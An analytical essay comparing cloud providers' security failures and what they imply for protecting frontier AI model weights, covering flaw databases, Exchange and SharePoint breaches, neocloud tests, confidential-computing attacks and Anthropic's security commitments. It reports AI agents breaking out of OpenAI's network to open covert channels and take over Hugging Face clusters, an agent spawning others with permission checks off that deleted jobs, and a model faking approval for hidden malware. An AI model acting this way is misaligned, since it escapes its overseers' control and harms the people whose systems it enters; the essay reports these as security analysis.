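The best-known counts support that view. Protocol's *6 'nightmare' cloud security flaws were found in Azure* (2022) cites the cloud security specialist Scott Piper, who listed eight critical flaws found between August 2021 and January 2022. Six were in Azure, two in AWS and none in Google Cloud. Piper's list became the basis of the Cloud Vulnerability Database, which he and two Wiz researchers launched in 2022, according to TechTarget's *Wiz launches open database to track cloud vulnerabilities*. The blog Cirriustech later counted the database's entries, the newest of which was from August 2023.

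| Entries in the database | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 46 | 23 |
| Critical | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Cross-tenant | 3 | 9 | 2 |

These figures depend heavily on judgement. According to Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of cloud flaws, and contributors supply their own estimates. Records are also incomplete. The entry for the actor-token flaw, *Entra ID actor token validation bug allowing cross-tenant global admin* (sapirxfed, 2025), has blank fields for how long the flaw was exploitable and whether attackers used it.

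A provider that discloses more of its flaws will look worse in a count. AWS had reached bulletin number 105 for 2026 by 10 September, when its *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) reported flaws in software for an AI tool that reviews customers' code for security problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks published flaws, warns that reporting practices differ enough between organisations to make such data noisy. It gives the example of Linux, whose count of published flaws rose sharply after its developers began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes.

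Azure has far more critical flaws on record than AWS, although AWS has more entries in total. Microsoft's defenders argue that researchers look harder at Azure, but if that were the whole explanation, Azure should have more entries of every kind. Some of AWS's entries are trivial complaints, so a fairer comparison leaves out everything rated low or not rated. Azure then has 10 critical flaws among 39 entries, AWS has 3 among 32 and Google has none among 20. The research teams at Wiz and Orca also told Protocol that they spent similar amounts of time on all three clouds.

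Orca's chief technology officer, Yoav Alon, thought Azure might be "a bit behind", but his counterpart at Wiz, Ami Luttwak, said nobody had the data to rank the providers. Luttwak had previously been chief technology officer of Microsoft's research and development unit in Israel. Finding one flaw also leads researchers to look for more. Wiz found ChaosDB by accident, and the discovery made researchers at several companies curious about what else they could find.

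The ratings also depend on whether researchers continue after a first success. Piper said that the researchers who found the two critical AWS flaws might have reached other customers if they had investigated further, whereas on Azure, researchers had proved they could. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect how far the researchers went. Rewards are a less likely explanation. Microsoft paid up to $60,000 for an Azure flaw in 2022, but Google has since paid $150,000 or more for single findings, and its recorded cross-tenant flaws are still less serious than Azure's.

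Google's parent, Alphabet, now owns Wiz, which gives Wiz a commercial reason to publicise Azure's flaws. This cannot have influenced ChaosDB or the other Azure flaws that Wiz found in 2021 and early 2022, when it was an independent start-up. Microsoft also confirmed and fixed those flaws, so they were real, though ownership could bias which flaws the public hears about. But Wiz found three of the six critical Azure flaws in Piper's tally and neither of the two AWS flaws, so without Wiz the tally for those months would have been three for Azure and two for AWS.

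Later findings by people outside Wiz support the same conclusion. Dirk-jan Mollema found the actor-token flaw, and Haakon Gulbrandsrud found the flaws in API Connections. The bias from Wiz's ownership may matter more in future, because Wiz could report a Google flaw to Google, its parent company, without publishing it. Wiz also hosts the database, and although anyone can propose an addition, people can only propose flaws they know about.

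Azure's older identity systems are better understood as a cause of its security failures than as an excuse for them, because customers who use Azure today are still exposed to them. The stolen 2016 key and the actor-token flaw both involved such systems. Cirriustech describes a 2023 talk by the researcher Nestori Syynimaa about another, a hosted version of Microsoft's traditional login server. His colleagues used publicly known flaws that Microsoft had not patched to get into servers it managed. AWS began in 2006 without decades of office logins to support, which is partly luck, but its customers still benefit.

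### What no thefts in twenty years can show

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a signing key from AWS in its roughly 20 years of operation, while Microsoft has lost one. Suppose such thefts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability of none in 20 years is

e^(−20r)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent when 20r is about 3, so r is about 0.15 a year. A clean record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one theft every seven years. A provider that lost a key once a decade would have a 14 per cent chance of a clean record over the same period. If only half of all thefts become known, the limit doubles to 0.3 a year.

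Microsoft's single theft is just as uninformative. One event in 20 years is compatible, at the same confidence, with any rate from about 0.001 to 0.28 a year, which covers nearly the whole range compatible with AWS's record. Given one theft between the two companies, the victim would be Microsoft half the time if both were equally likely to lose a key, and five times in six if Microsoft were five times as likely. Someone who began with even odds between those two possibilities should therefore move only to five to three in favour of the second. Chance alone would become an unlikely explanation, at about 3 per cent, only after five thefts at Microsoft and none at AWS.

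The choice of category further weakens the comparison. People compare the providers on stolen signing keys because Microsoft lost one. If the comparison were about spies tapping the cables between data centres, Google would have one known case and Microsoft none.

Counts of flaws include more events, so they can support firmer conclusions. The database lists ten critical flaws at Azure and three at AWS. If a critical flaw were equally likely to turn up at either provider, Azure would have ten or more of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time. But that calculation treats each discovery as independent, and some researchers searched Azure because others had found flaws there. If half of Azure's ten were such follow-ups, excluding them would leave five at Azure and three at AWS, and Azure would have at least five of those eight by chance 36 per cent of the time.

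### Evidence about design

A provider's design can show how bad a failure would be, even if none has happened yet. Suppose two providers each have one signing key stolen every ten years. The first provider's key covers a single customer and expires within a day, while the second's opens almost any mailbox in the world and has been valid for seven years. Both records would show the same number of thefts, but the harm would be thousands of times greater at the second provider.

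The same kind of mistake has had very different effects at different providers. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* compares the AWS database flaw of 2021 with Oracle's AttachMe, each caused by a missing check. At AWS each managed database had its own host, so an attacker could read files only on a machine they were already renting. At Oracle the missing check was in a service shared by every customer, and the disk identifiers an attacker needed sometimes appeared in public code. Oracle also kept the start-up disks of deleted machines by default, which left more disks for an attacker to attach.

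A test of a design is stronger evidence than a description of it. Microsoft sensibly had separate keys for personal and company accounts, but its mail system accepted the wrong kind. The most useful evidence comes from outsiders who try the same attack on more than one provider. AWS did better than Google against the *Rain* attack, and Google did better than Azure when Wiz took over machines running managed PostgreSQL. These tests cover few providers and only particular services, but their results depend much less on how many people were looking for flaws.

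On this evidence, Azure has had the weakest separation between customers of the three largest clouds, and the difference is probably real. AWS has done best on separation, but CodeBreach is a reason not to assume the same of everything it runs. In that case, a credential taken from one build gave administrator rights over several repositories, including one that every AWS customer who opened the Console depended on. Oracle's method of signing requests limits what a stolen key can open, but AttachMe and the old login servers show that other parts of its cloud were less carefully secured. There are too few comparative tests to rank Oracle against the other three.

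## Whether smaller providers or one's own servers are safer

A customer that leaves Azure because of its security record has to move its files to another hyperscaler, a smaller cloud company or its own servers, any of which can also fail. A provider's failures count against it only to the extent that the customer would have done better elsewhere.

The case for hyperscalers rests on their scale. They can pay for specialists in hypervisors and intrusion detection that an ordinary company could not afford or keep busy, and they can design their own hardware, as Google did with its Titan chip. They can also often fix a flaw for every customer at once, without waiting for each customer to install a patch.

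Large providers' scale also creates risks. One flaw can reach every customer of a service, as CosmosEscape did in Cosmos DB. A state might well spend a year breaking into a company that holds the files of thousands of hospitals, even if it would never spend that long on a single hospital.

### Self-run Exchange and SharePoint servers

Microsoft's Exchange email and SharePoint document systems allow a rough comparison, because customers can run them on their own servers or use a version Microsoft hosts.

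In early 2021 Chinese hackers exploited four previously unknown flaws in Exchange servers that organizations ran themselves. Microsoft released emergency fixes on 2 March. Microsoft (2021) put the number of Exchange servers at nearly 400,000 on 1 March. A little over 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March, and about 82,000 on 12 March. The Record reported that about 30,000 were still vulnerable three weeks after the fixes came out. Microsoft said Exchange Online, its hosted version, was not vulnerable.

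Early estimates of the damage were too high, or counted something broader. On 5 March KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported at least 30,000 hacked organisations in the United States. The Record quotes later FBI figures of more than 60,000 US entities targeted and more than 12,700 breached. At the end of March, hundreds of American servers still contained web shells, small programs that let the intruders return. A court then authorised the US Department of Justice to clean up hundreds of these computers itself, according to the department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* (2026).

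Much the same happened to SharePoint in July 2025. Three Chinese groups were exploiting flaws in self-run servers by 7 July, Exchange Monitor reports. Microsoft's regular July update only partly fixed the flaws, and the company did not publish complete fixes for all supported versions until 21 July. In *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft also told customers to replace their servers' "machine keys", which SharePoint uses to recognise data it has signed. An intruder who had copied those keys could get back into a patched server. SharePoint Online, the hosted version, was again unaffected.

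The European security firm Eye Security scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July and found 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries (*SharePoint Attacks*, 2025). Thirty per cent of the infections were in government. The number of infections was still rising after Microsoft's emergency patches.

One victim, the US Energy Department, used both versions. The department, which includes the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said it was "minimally impacted", partly because it made wide use of Microsoft's cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post. The explanation is plausible, though a spokesperson has reason to play down a breach.

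| Attack | Known victims with self-run servers | Known victims on Microsoft's hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | More than 12,700 US organisations | None reported |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | None reported | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
| SharePoint, 2025 | At least 145 organisations | None reported |

Patching has not become much faster since. About a week after Microsoft fixed another exploited SharePoint flaw in 2026, administrators had patched fewer than 200 exposed servers and more than 1,300 were still vulnerable, according to SC Media's *Actively exploited SharePoint spoofing bug continues to threaten over 1,300 instances*.

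Microsoft can now protect self-run Exchange servers with some of the speed of a hosted service. On 6 December 2026 it disclosed an Exchange flaw that attackers were already using and for which it had no patch. Exchange Online did not have the flaw. Microsoft's *Addressing the Exchange Server December 2026 vulnerability CVE-2026-145693* (2026) explains that servers with recent updates automatically receive a temporary protection through a service introduced in September 2021. Microsoft no longer supports the older Exchange 2016 and 2019, and describes them as "permanently vulnerable".

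### How much of the difference is due to hosting

For an ordinary organisation, the comparison strongly favours cloud hosting. SMU (2025), an American university, told its staff and students that they could relax about the SharePoint attacks because Microsoft's security teams handled patches and monitoring. They were right to relax about those attacks, but the overall comparison is less clear than this example suggests.

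The hackers used the flaws in Exchange before any patch existed, so slow patching can't explain all the losses. US prosecutors allege that one of them, Xu Zewei, had broken into a Texas university through Exchange by 30 January 2021, more than a month before Microsoft released the fixes. Either the hosted version of Exchange must have lacked the flaws, or Microsoft must have blocked the attack there first.

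Microsoft also wrote the software on both sides of the comparison. Customers who promptly installed its July 2025 update were still exposed, which was Microsoft's failure, not theirs. Scroxton (2026) reports in *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* that Microsoft accidentally left a SharePoint flaw out of its May 2026 bulletin, and that attackers were exploiting it by July. Part of the apparent danger of running one's own servers therefore comes from running Microsoft's software on them. ProPublica points out that Microsoft earns more when customers move to the online version of SharePoint. That doesn't show that Microsoft neglects the self-run version, but the company does benefit commercially from the comparison.

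Cloud providers patch the services they host, but a customer who rents a machine has to patch the software they install on it. Censys (2025), which scans the internet, found 9,665 self-run SharePoint systems exposed in August 2025, about 47 per cent of them on networks that Microsoft owns. Most of the systems on Microsoft's networks were presumably customers' own installations on rented Azure machines. AI developers mostly rent machines and install their own software, so they benefit less from the provider's quick patching than a university using SharePoint Online does.

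Self-run servers and cloud services are not always separate. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain unpatched against critical hybrid flaw* (2025) describes a flaw that let an intruder who controlled a self-run Exchange server extend that control into the organisation's linked cloud. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that a state group had used an AI agent to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, whose software many IT contractors use to manage their clients' systems. The group then abused applications' credentials across customers of Microsoft 365, the hosted suite that includes Exchange Online.

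### Smaller AI clouds

Companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, now host some of the work of the largest AI developers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these companies, tested 32 clusters (groups of linked machines) from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers looked for outdated software and wrong settings that public documents already described, in some cases for more than three years, and found no new kinds of flaw.

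At one provider, several customers shared machines and a control plane, against the advice of the management software's maker. The software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, and a management program on every machine was reachable from the internet. Testers found three possible routes to other customers, built an attack using one of them in an afternoon, and demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. Another customer on the system was a well-known company that runs AI models for the public, so an intruder could have read its users' prompts or altered the replies. The provider took a few months to fix the problem.

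Another provider's monitoring system used a single key that gave access to every customer's logs, including those of banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. The logs contained information such as project names and how busy the chips were, but not the customers' files.

The testers also found problems on the fast networks that connect AI chips. On one network, the provider had left a default setting active, which let the testers list 532 machines and connections, including those of other customers. On another, the provider had not set one of the protective keys and blamed the rush to hand over the machines. That provider also held a single key that gave it full control of every machine in the cluster.

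NVIDIAScape, the container escape that NVIDIA fixed in 2025, still worked at some providers a year later. At several providers, the testers escaped their container and took control of the virtual machine around it, but went no further.

Renting a whole physical server avoids many of these problems, but not all. Many AI servers contain a BlueField card, a small NVIDIA computer that handles networking and keeps customers separated from each other. By default, the server's administrator can control the card, and the customer is the administrator of a rented server. The testers found at least one server where the customer had a way to access the card. Wiping the server's disk does not wipe the card, so one customer could leave altered software there for the next.

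Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had serious faults, so their evidence doesn't establish the "most" in the title. Larger providers also made mistakes, such as Azure's use of an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. But some of the neoclouds' faults were far easier to find than those in the hyperscalers' systems. Wiz needed original research to get into Cosmos DB, whereas a moderately skilled attacker could have exploited these faults by following published instructions. Neoclouds also do less to encourage people to report flaws. Nanos and colleagues know of only one, Together, that pays outsiders for finding them, while Azure and Google Cloud offer six-figure rewards.

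### The October 2026 breaches

Real attacks followed within weeks. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a report for Wiz, lists nine companies that disclosed incidents in October, plus three added later. The companies, which help developers build, run or use AI software, include Fireworks AI, Lightning AI, Railway and NVIDIA's Brev.

Most of the companies had not yet published technical details, but according to the public reports, the attackers were looking for customers' stored settings, especially keys that give access to AI models. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning traced their breaches to stolen credentials. Railway suspected its build system, and OpenCode suspected an old system that it still had running. Three of the companies saw signs that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack. Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach.

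Wiz found that someone tested two business customers' keys within 30 minutes of their theft from the platform. Four days later, the thieves began using one of the keys heavily, making about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon's Bedrock service over 30 hours. About 90 per cent of the calls succeeded. Individual users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and someone claimed on social media that about $371,000 in cryptocurrency had been stolen through keys kept at Railway.

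The stolen keys let thieves use models at the key owners' expense, but did not let them copy the weights. OpenCode and CommandCode say the attackers wanted to train other models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. The breaches are still relevant to keeping weights safe, because a platform that loses one kind of stored key could lose another, including one that gives access to a developer's storage.

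Twelve breaches in about a month is a bad result for any group of companies, but nobody has counted how many similar platforms were not breached. Wiz's owner, Alphabet, also competes with some of the breached companies. The list includes companies with very different systems and causes of failure, so a single shared component probably doesn't explain the breaches.

### Owners whom states target by name

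These comparisons mostly measure how often ordinary customers are harmed. That is the right measure for a small firm without a security team, and it favors a large provider. It suits a frontier AI developer less well, because such a developer has a large security team and a few files that a foreign state may specifically want.

The Justice Department's case against Xu describes both opportunistic and targeted attacks. Prosecutors say that Chinese contractors search widely for vulnerable computers and then look for anything they can sell. They also say that in February 2020 an intelligence officer told Xu to get into the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists at a Texas university, and that Xu later confirmed he had the contents. Prompt patching protects well against opportunistic attacks, but less well against an attacker ordered to get one person's files, who can try other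 methods when the first one fails.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the better choice can differ between the two kinds of owner.

| Owner and location | Yearly chance of theft in a wide attack | Yearly chance of theft in an attack aimed at this owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm, own servers | 5% | 0.01% | About 5% |
| Ordinary firm, hyperscaler | 0.2% | 0.05% | About 0.25% |
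| AI developer, own servers | 0.3% | 4% | About 4.3% |
| AI developer, hyperscaler | 0.2% | 2% or 8% | About 2.2% or 8.2% |

The ordinary firm should choose the hyperscaler even though a targeted theft is five times as likely there. For the AI developer, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the risk of targeted theft at the hyperscaler is 2 or 8 per cent, and the Exchange and SharePoint figures provide almost no evidence about that.

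Storm-0558 shows why the average can mislead. The stolen key put nearly every Exchange Online customer at risk, but the group chose only 22 organisations, so a typical customer's chance of being attacked was tiny. A customer that is a high priority for a spy agency isn't protected by being one of many, and has to assume that an attacker who finds a flaw affecting every customer will use it on them first.

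Leaving the hyperscalers would not make a leading AI developer much less attractive to spies, since its own files are already worth a state's effort to steal. It could reduce the number of people and systems with access to those files, and a system built for one customer doesn't need most of the features that have caused cross-tenant flaws. But the developer would have to build and monitor the kind of systems that hyperscalers have spent two decades learning to protect. With a smaller provider, the developer can take over part of that work. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier developers rent whole machines from neoclouds and generally limit the operator to read-only access. That makes tampering harder, but anyone with that access can still copy any weights it lets them read.

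A large security team doesn't guarantee safety either. According to Nanos and colleagues, in May 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and, from 26 May, to reach the internet. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, when heavy use made the server fail, and repaired it. The agents had a new channel by 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and gained control of several of its clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected what its agents had been doing.

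These agents started inside OpenAI's network, which made their task easier than an outside spy's. Even so, OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI developers, took about eight weeks to notice the first break-in, and its fix held for only four days.

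## From cloud incidents to the custody of AI model weights

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier model weights from a hyperscaler. Using the providers' other failures as evidence about weights therefore takes an argument, and a plausible one goes like this:

1. Large cloud providers have lost secrets that they ranked among their most precious.
2. States value frontier weights at least as highly as those secrets.
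3. The routes that worked, or that researchers showed would work, also lead to weights.
4. Capable attackers will try them.
5. Developers should therefore expect weights on rented machines to be at risk from states.

The conclusion doesn't specify how capable the attacker is. A state might assign one officer with a list of leaked passwords, or a thousand specialists who spend years on a single target. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

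| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy victims | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state groups on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
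| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND has since revised these 2024 definitions. Storm-0558 probably belongs in the fourth row, though outsiders don't know what the operation cost. A developer would need roughly SL4 to withstand a group like that, and SL5 if a leading state made the weights a top priority.

### What providers have lost and what states want

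Microsoft's key fits the first premise well, because the Cyber Safety Review Board compared such keys to a provider's crown jewels. Google reportedly lost the source code of its login system in 2009. AWS has no known loss of that kind, so the premise holds for only some large providers. Microsoft had left its key valid for years after its planned retirement, and a developer presumably watches its newest model more closely than Microsoft watched that key.

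But a signing key is easier to protect than model weights because it can stay inside an HSM. No HSM can hold and run a frontier model, so the weights have to be in the memory of ordinary AI servers, often in many buildings at once.

The second premise is stronger than the argument needs. A state only has to value weights enough to pay for an operation to steal them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. A developer has some interest in saying so, but a stolen copy has no safeguards and could give a state a model it cannot buy. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking ability.

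However, according to the same commentary, GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, and anyone can download it. If so, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos 5, whereas the state that read the email of officials preparing for a summit had no other way to get it. The second premise is therefore much stronger for unreleased models than for models that a free one matches within a few months.

### Which failures reach weights

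| Kind of failure | Does it reach weights? | Best obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Yes, if the forged user can read the files or grant access to them | A second approval, outside the provider's login system |
| Control-plane flaw | Yes, to stored copies and sometimes to running ones | Encryption keys that the developer holds |
| Database flaw | Only through credentials or settings in the database | Keeping those credentials elsewhere |
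| Escape or side channel | Only from a machine that shares hardware with the weights | Dedicated machines |
| Insider at the host | Yes | Confidential computing, in part |
| Insider at the developer | Yes | A second approval and limits on outbound data |

The actor-token flaw of 2025 is the clearest example of a forged identity that could have given an attacker access to model weights. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, and some address this kind of attack, including approval by two people, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and rules that reject privileged commands from unapproved networks. A control is much less useful against such an attack if the cloud provider enforces it, because a flaw in the provider's identity system may let the attacker bypass the control too, as actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access.

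With a control-plane flaw, the attacker may not need to pose as the developer at all. Oracle's missing check in 2022 let any customer attach certain disks belonging to others. Keys held by the developer help a good deal against this:

1. The developer encrypts the weight files with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a master key in its own HSM, outside the cloud.
2. A machine that needs the model sends the encrypted data key to the developer's key service.
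3. The key service checks the machine and returns the data key.
4. The machine decrypts the weights into its memory.

Customer-held keys protect stored copies of the weights well but give running copies hardly any protection. An attacker who copies the disk gets only encrypted files. The protection fails at step 3 if the key service relies on the provider to identify the machine requesting the key. It also ends at step 4, because someone who controls the machine's host can usually read the decrypted weights.

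Database flaws expose model weights less directly. Even with CosmosEscape, an attacker would have needed a second step to reach the weights, such as finding a storage credential in a database. Wiz warned that a flaw in such basic infrastructure can spread to the services built on it, but nobody has demonstrated a complete attack from a database flaw to model weights.

A developer that rents whole clusters for itself avoids most of the danger from escapes and side channels. It is still exposed through the provider's shared management systems, which were the weak point in Azurescape.

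So the third premise is right about forged administrator identities, control-plane flaws and insiders, but database flaws and escapes mostly give an attacker a starting point. This difference also matters when comparing providers, because Azure's worst recent flaws include some of the more dangerous kinds.

### Confidential computing and physical access

Confidential computing is the main technical defense against a hostile host. The processor signs a statement of what software the machine is running, called an attestation, and the developer's key service releases the data key only after checking it. In principle, neither the provider's staff, nor its hypervisor, nor anyone who has compromised either can read the weights.

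In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on this design, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with access to the server puts a small device between the processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the other two. The attacks exploit the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. By watching for repeats, WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret key that signs attestations. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory and could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips.

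With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. The developer's key service then sends the data key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these products. Hackers working from another country can't use these methods without an accomplice in the building, so confidential computing still helps against most of the attackers in this record. It gives much weaker protection against the host itself, because the host has physical access to the machines.

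### Limits on outbound data

A model's replies are much smaller than its weight files, so a developer can limit outgoing data to a rate that allows the replies but makes copying the weights slow. A site that produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out about four megabytes a second. With a limit at that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need almost three days to copy a one-terabyte model, which could take minutes without a limit. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of the traffic without being noticed would need about 290 days.

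Limits of this kind are among the best defences against intruders who have taken over a machine inside the cluster. They do less against an attacker with access to the control plane, who might copy a stored disk to another account without using the restricted connection. That copy would still be unreadable if the developer held the keys, so each defence stops some attacks that the other doesn't. A host that ran the network equipment could also change the limit.

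The developer still has to notice the attempt. In plans it first published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) included fake model weights as bait for intruders and automatic alerts on access to the real ones. In its August 2026 report, the company disclosed gaps elsewhere. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Automated monitoring didn't cover any of this, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. rud.is also notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls on weights, without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work as a whole.

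Every additional host adds risk. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its model weights with five hosts, each with an independent 2 per cent chance a year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10 per cent. If one of the five has a 10 per cent chance instead, the total rises to 17 per cent. Anthropic says that protecting weights will get harder partly because its computing is spread across providers whose security is uneven.

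### Whether capable attackers will try

A rival that wants a model's abilities may not need its weights, because it can buy access and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. US agencies alleged in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published that month involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was distillation.

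Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them becomes clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. Distillation takes far less work than breaking into a hyperscaler, and the usual penalty is a closed account. But the attacker gets only an imitation of the model, and can't imitate one that the developer hasn't released.

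Developers are also making distillation harder. Anthropic now shows summaries in place of most of its models' detailed reasoning. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to shorten the passages the main model writes between actions. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust", and says closing off routes like distillation makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. Attackers probably try to steal weights less often today because distillation is cheaper, but that may not last.

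The known losses of model weights did not require breaking into a cloud. Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model.

This silence is weaker evidence than the silence about stolen signing keys. A thief has to use a signing key against the victim's live systems, where somebody may notice, but a theft of weights could be detected only through the copying itself.

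The fourth premise is likely to be true of at least one state, given how many have the means and how little an attempt costs them. A modest form of the conclusion then follows, which is that weights on rented machines are at risk from states, though nobody can quantify the risk. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that its protections do not extend to states with new chains of unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's do. If so, weights on a developer's own machines are also at risk, and renting only changes the size of that risk.

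### AI on both sides

All of this evidence comes from years when people, rather than AI, found most of the flaws. Wiz credits an early version of Atlas, its AI vulnerability researcher, with assisting the CosmosEscape work, though it has not said which steps Atlas did. *AI security policy* (ekr, 2026) calls AI models a "powerful dual-use cybersecurity tool" because attackers and defenders can use the same ability.

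Whether past rates predict future ones depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose attackers would find a particular flaw at an average rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d. The chance that attackers find it first is

a / (a + d)

If defenders find flaws three times as fast as attackers, attackers get to 5 of every 20 first. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still get to 5 of the 20 first, but in a tenth of the time. The number of attacks per year could rise steeply even if AI favours neither side. It would fall again once the old flaws ran out, provided that engineers and the AI systems now writing code for them did not add new ones as quickly.

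AI may not speed up repairs as much as it speeds up the search for flaws. If attackers find a flaw at a yearly rate a, and the repair takes T years, the chance that they find it before the repair is finished is 1 − e^(−aT). Microsoft took about eight months to remove the master key behind CosmosEscape. If attackers had been finding other ways to that key at a rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance over those eight months would have been about 3 per cent. At ten times the rate, it would have been 28 per cent.

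Providers can search their own source code, while an attacker must probe most cloud services from outside. This gives providers one lasting advantage, except in public code such as KVM.

AI also blurs RAND's attacker classes, which are defined by people and money. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI as having closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual attackers. An operation that took ten experts in 2024 may soon take one person, and many more attackers could then carry it out against a system built for SL3.

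In a UK AI Security Institute test with safeguards off and internet access on, models working alone took action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. Wiz's researchers had hidden their code in much the same way to get into AWS's repositories. Past rates probably understate the danger over the next year or two and are very weak evidence about the years after that.

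### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic sets out its commitments on weight theft in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy that it has revised eight times since 2023. The May 2025 version required a standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. Under that standard, Anthropic would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied the standard that month, with Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

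The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and is much less specific.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and criminals | Protection against "corporate espionage teams", criminal groups and others | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections; precautions against "opportunistic theft" recommended to all developers |
| States | Untargeted campaigns in scope; campaigns aimed at Anthropic out of scope | Roughly RAND's SL4 for more dangerous models, as a recommendation to the industry |
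| Insiders | Those with access to systems that process weights out of scope | Controls on everyone up to the chief executive, recommended once AI can automate AI research |
| Partners' data centres | Anthropic must document how models meet the standard there | No such clause |

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded insiders from the threats its standard covers, having previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a trick for bypassing the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft. RAND made reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3, so Anthropic's standard fell short of SL3 on this point.

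Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that ASL-3 had proved feasible. Higher levels looked harder. An unofficial copy of the same post, on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic now treats SL4 as a level the whole industry should reach and declines to promise it alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company has also started two experimental projects on stronger security.

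### The dispute over good faith

In November 2025 Microsoft began offering Claude, which already ran at Amazon and Google. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded by publishing an accusation he had sent to Anthropic a month or two earlier. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for its hosts.
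2. Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to take them. The team could alter access records or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running machine. Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing described protections that most data centres lacked.
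5. Anthropic was therefore probably in breach of its policy.

Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. Habryka did not call the arrangement reckless, and was unsure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he could not discuss particular partners. When asked whether this covered a theft backed by executives at a host, he pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

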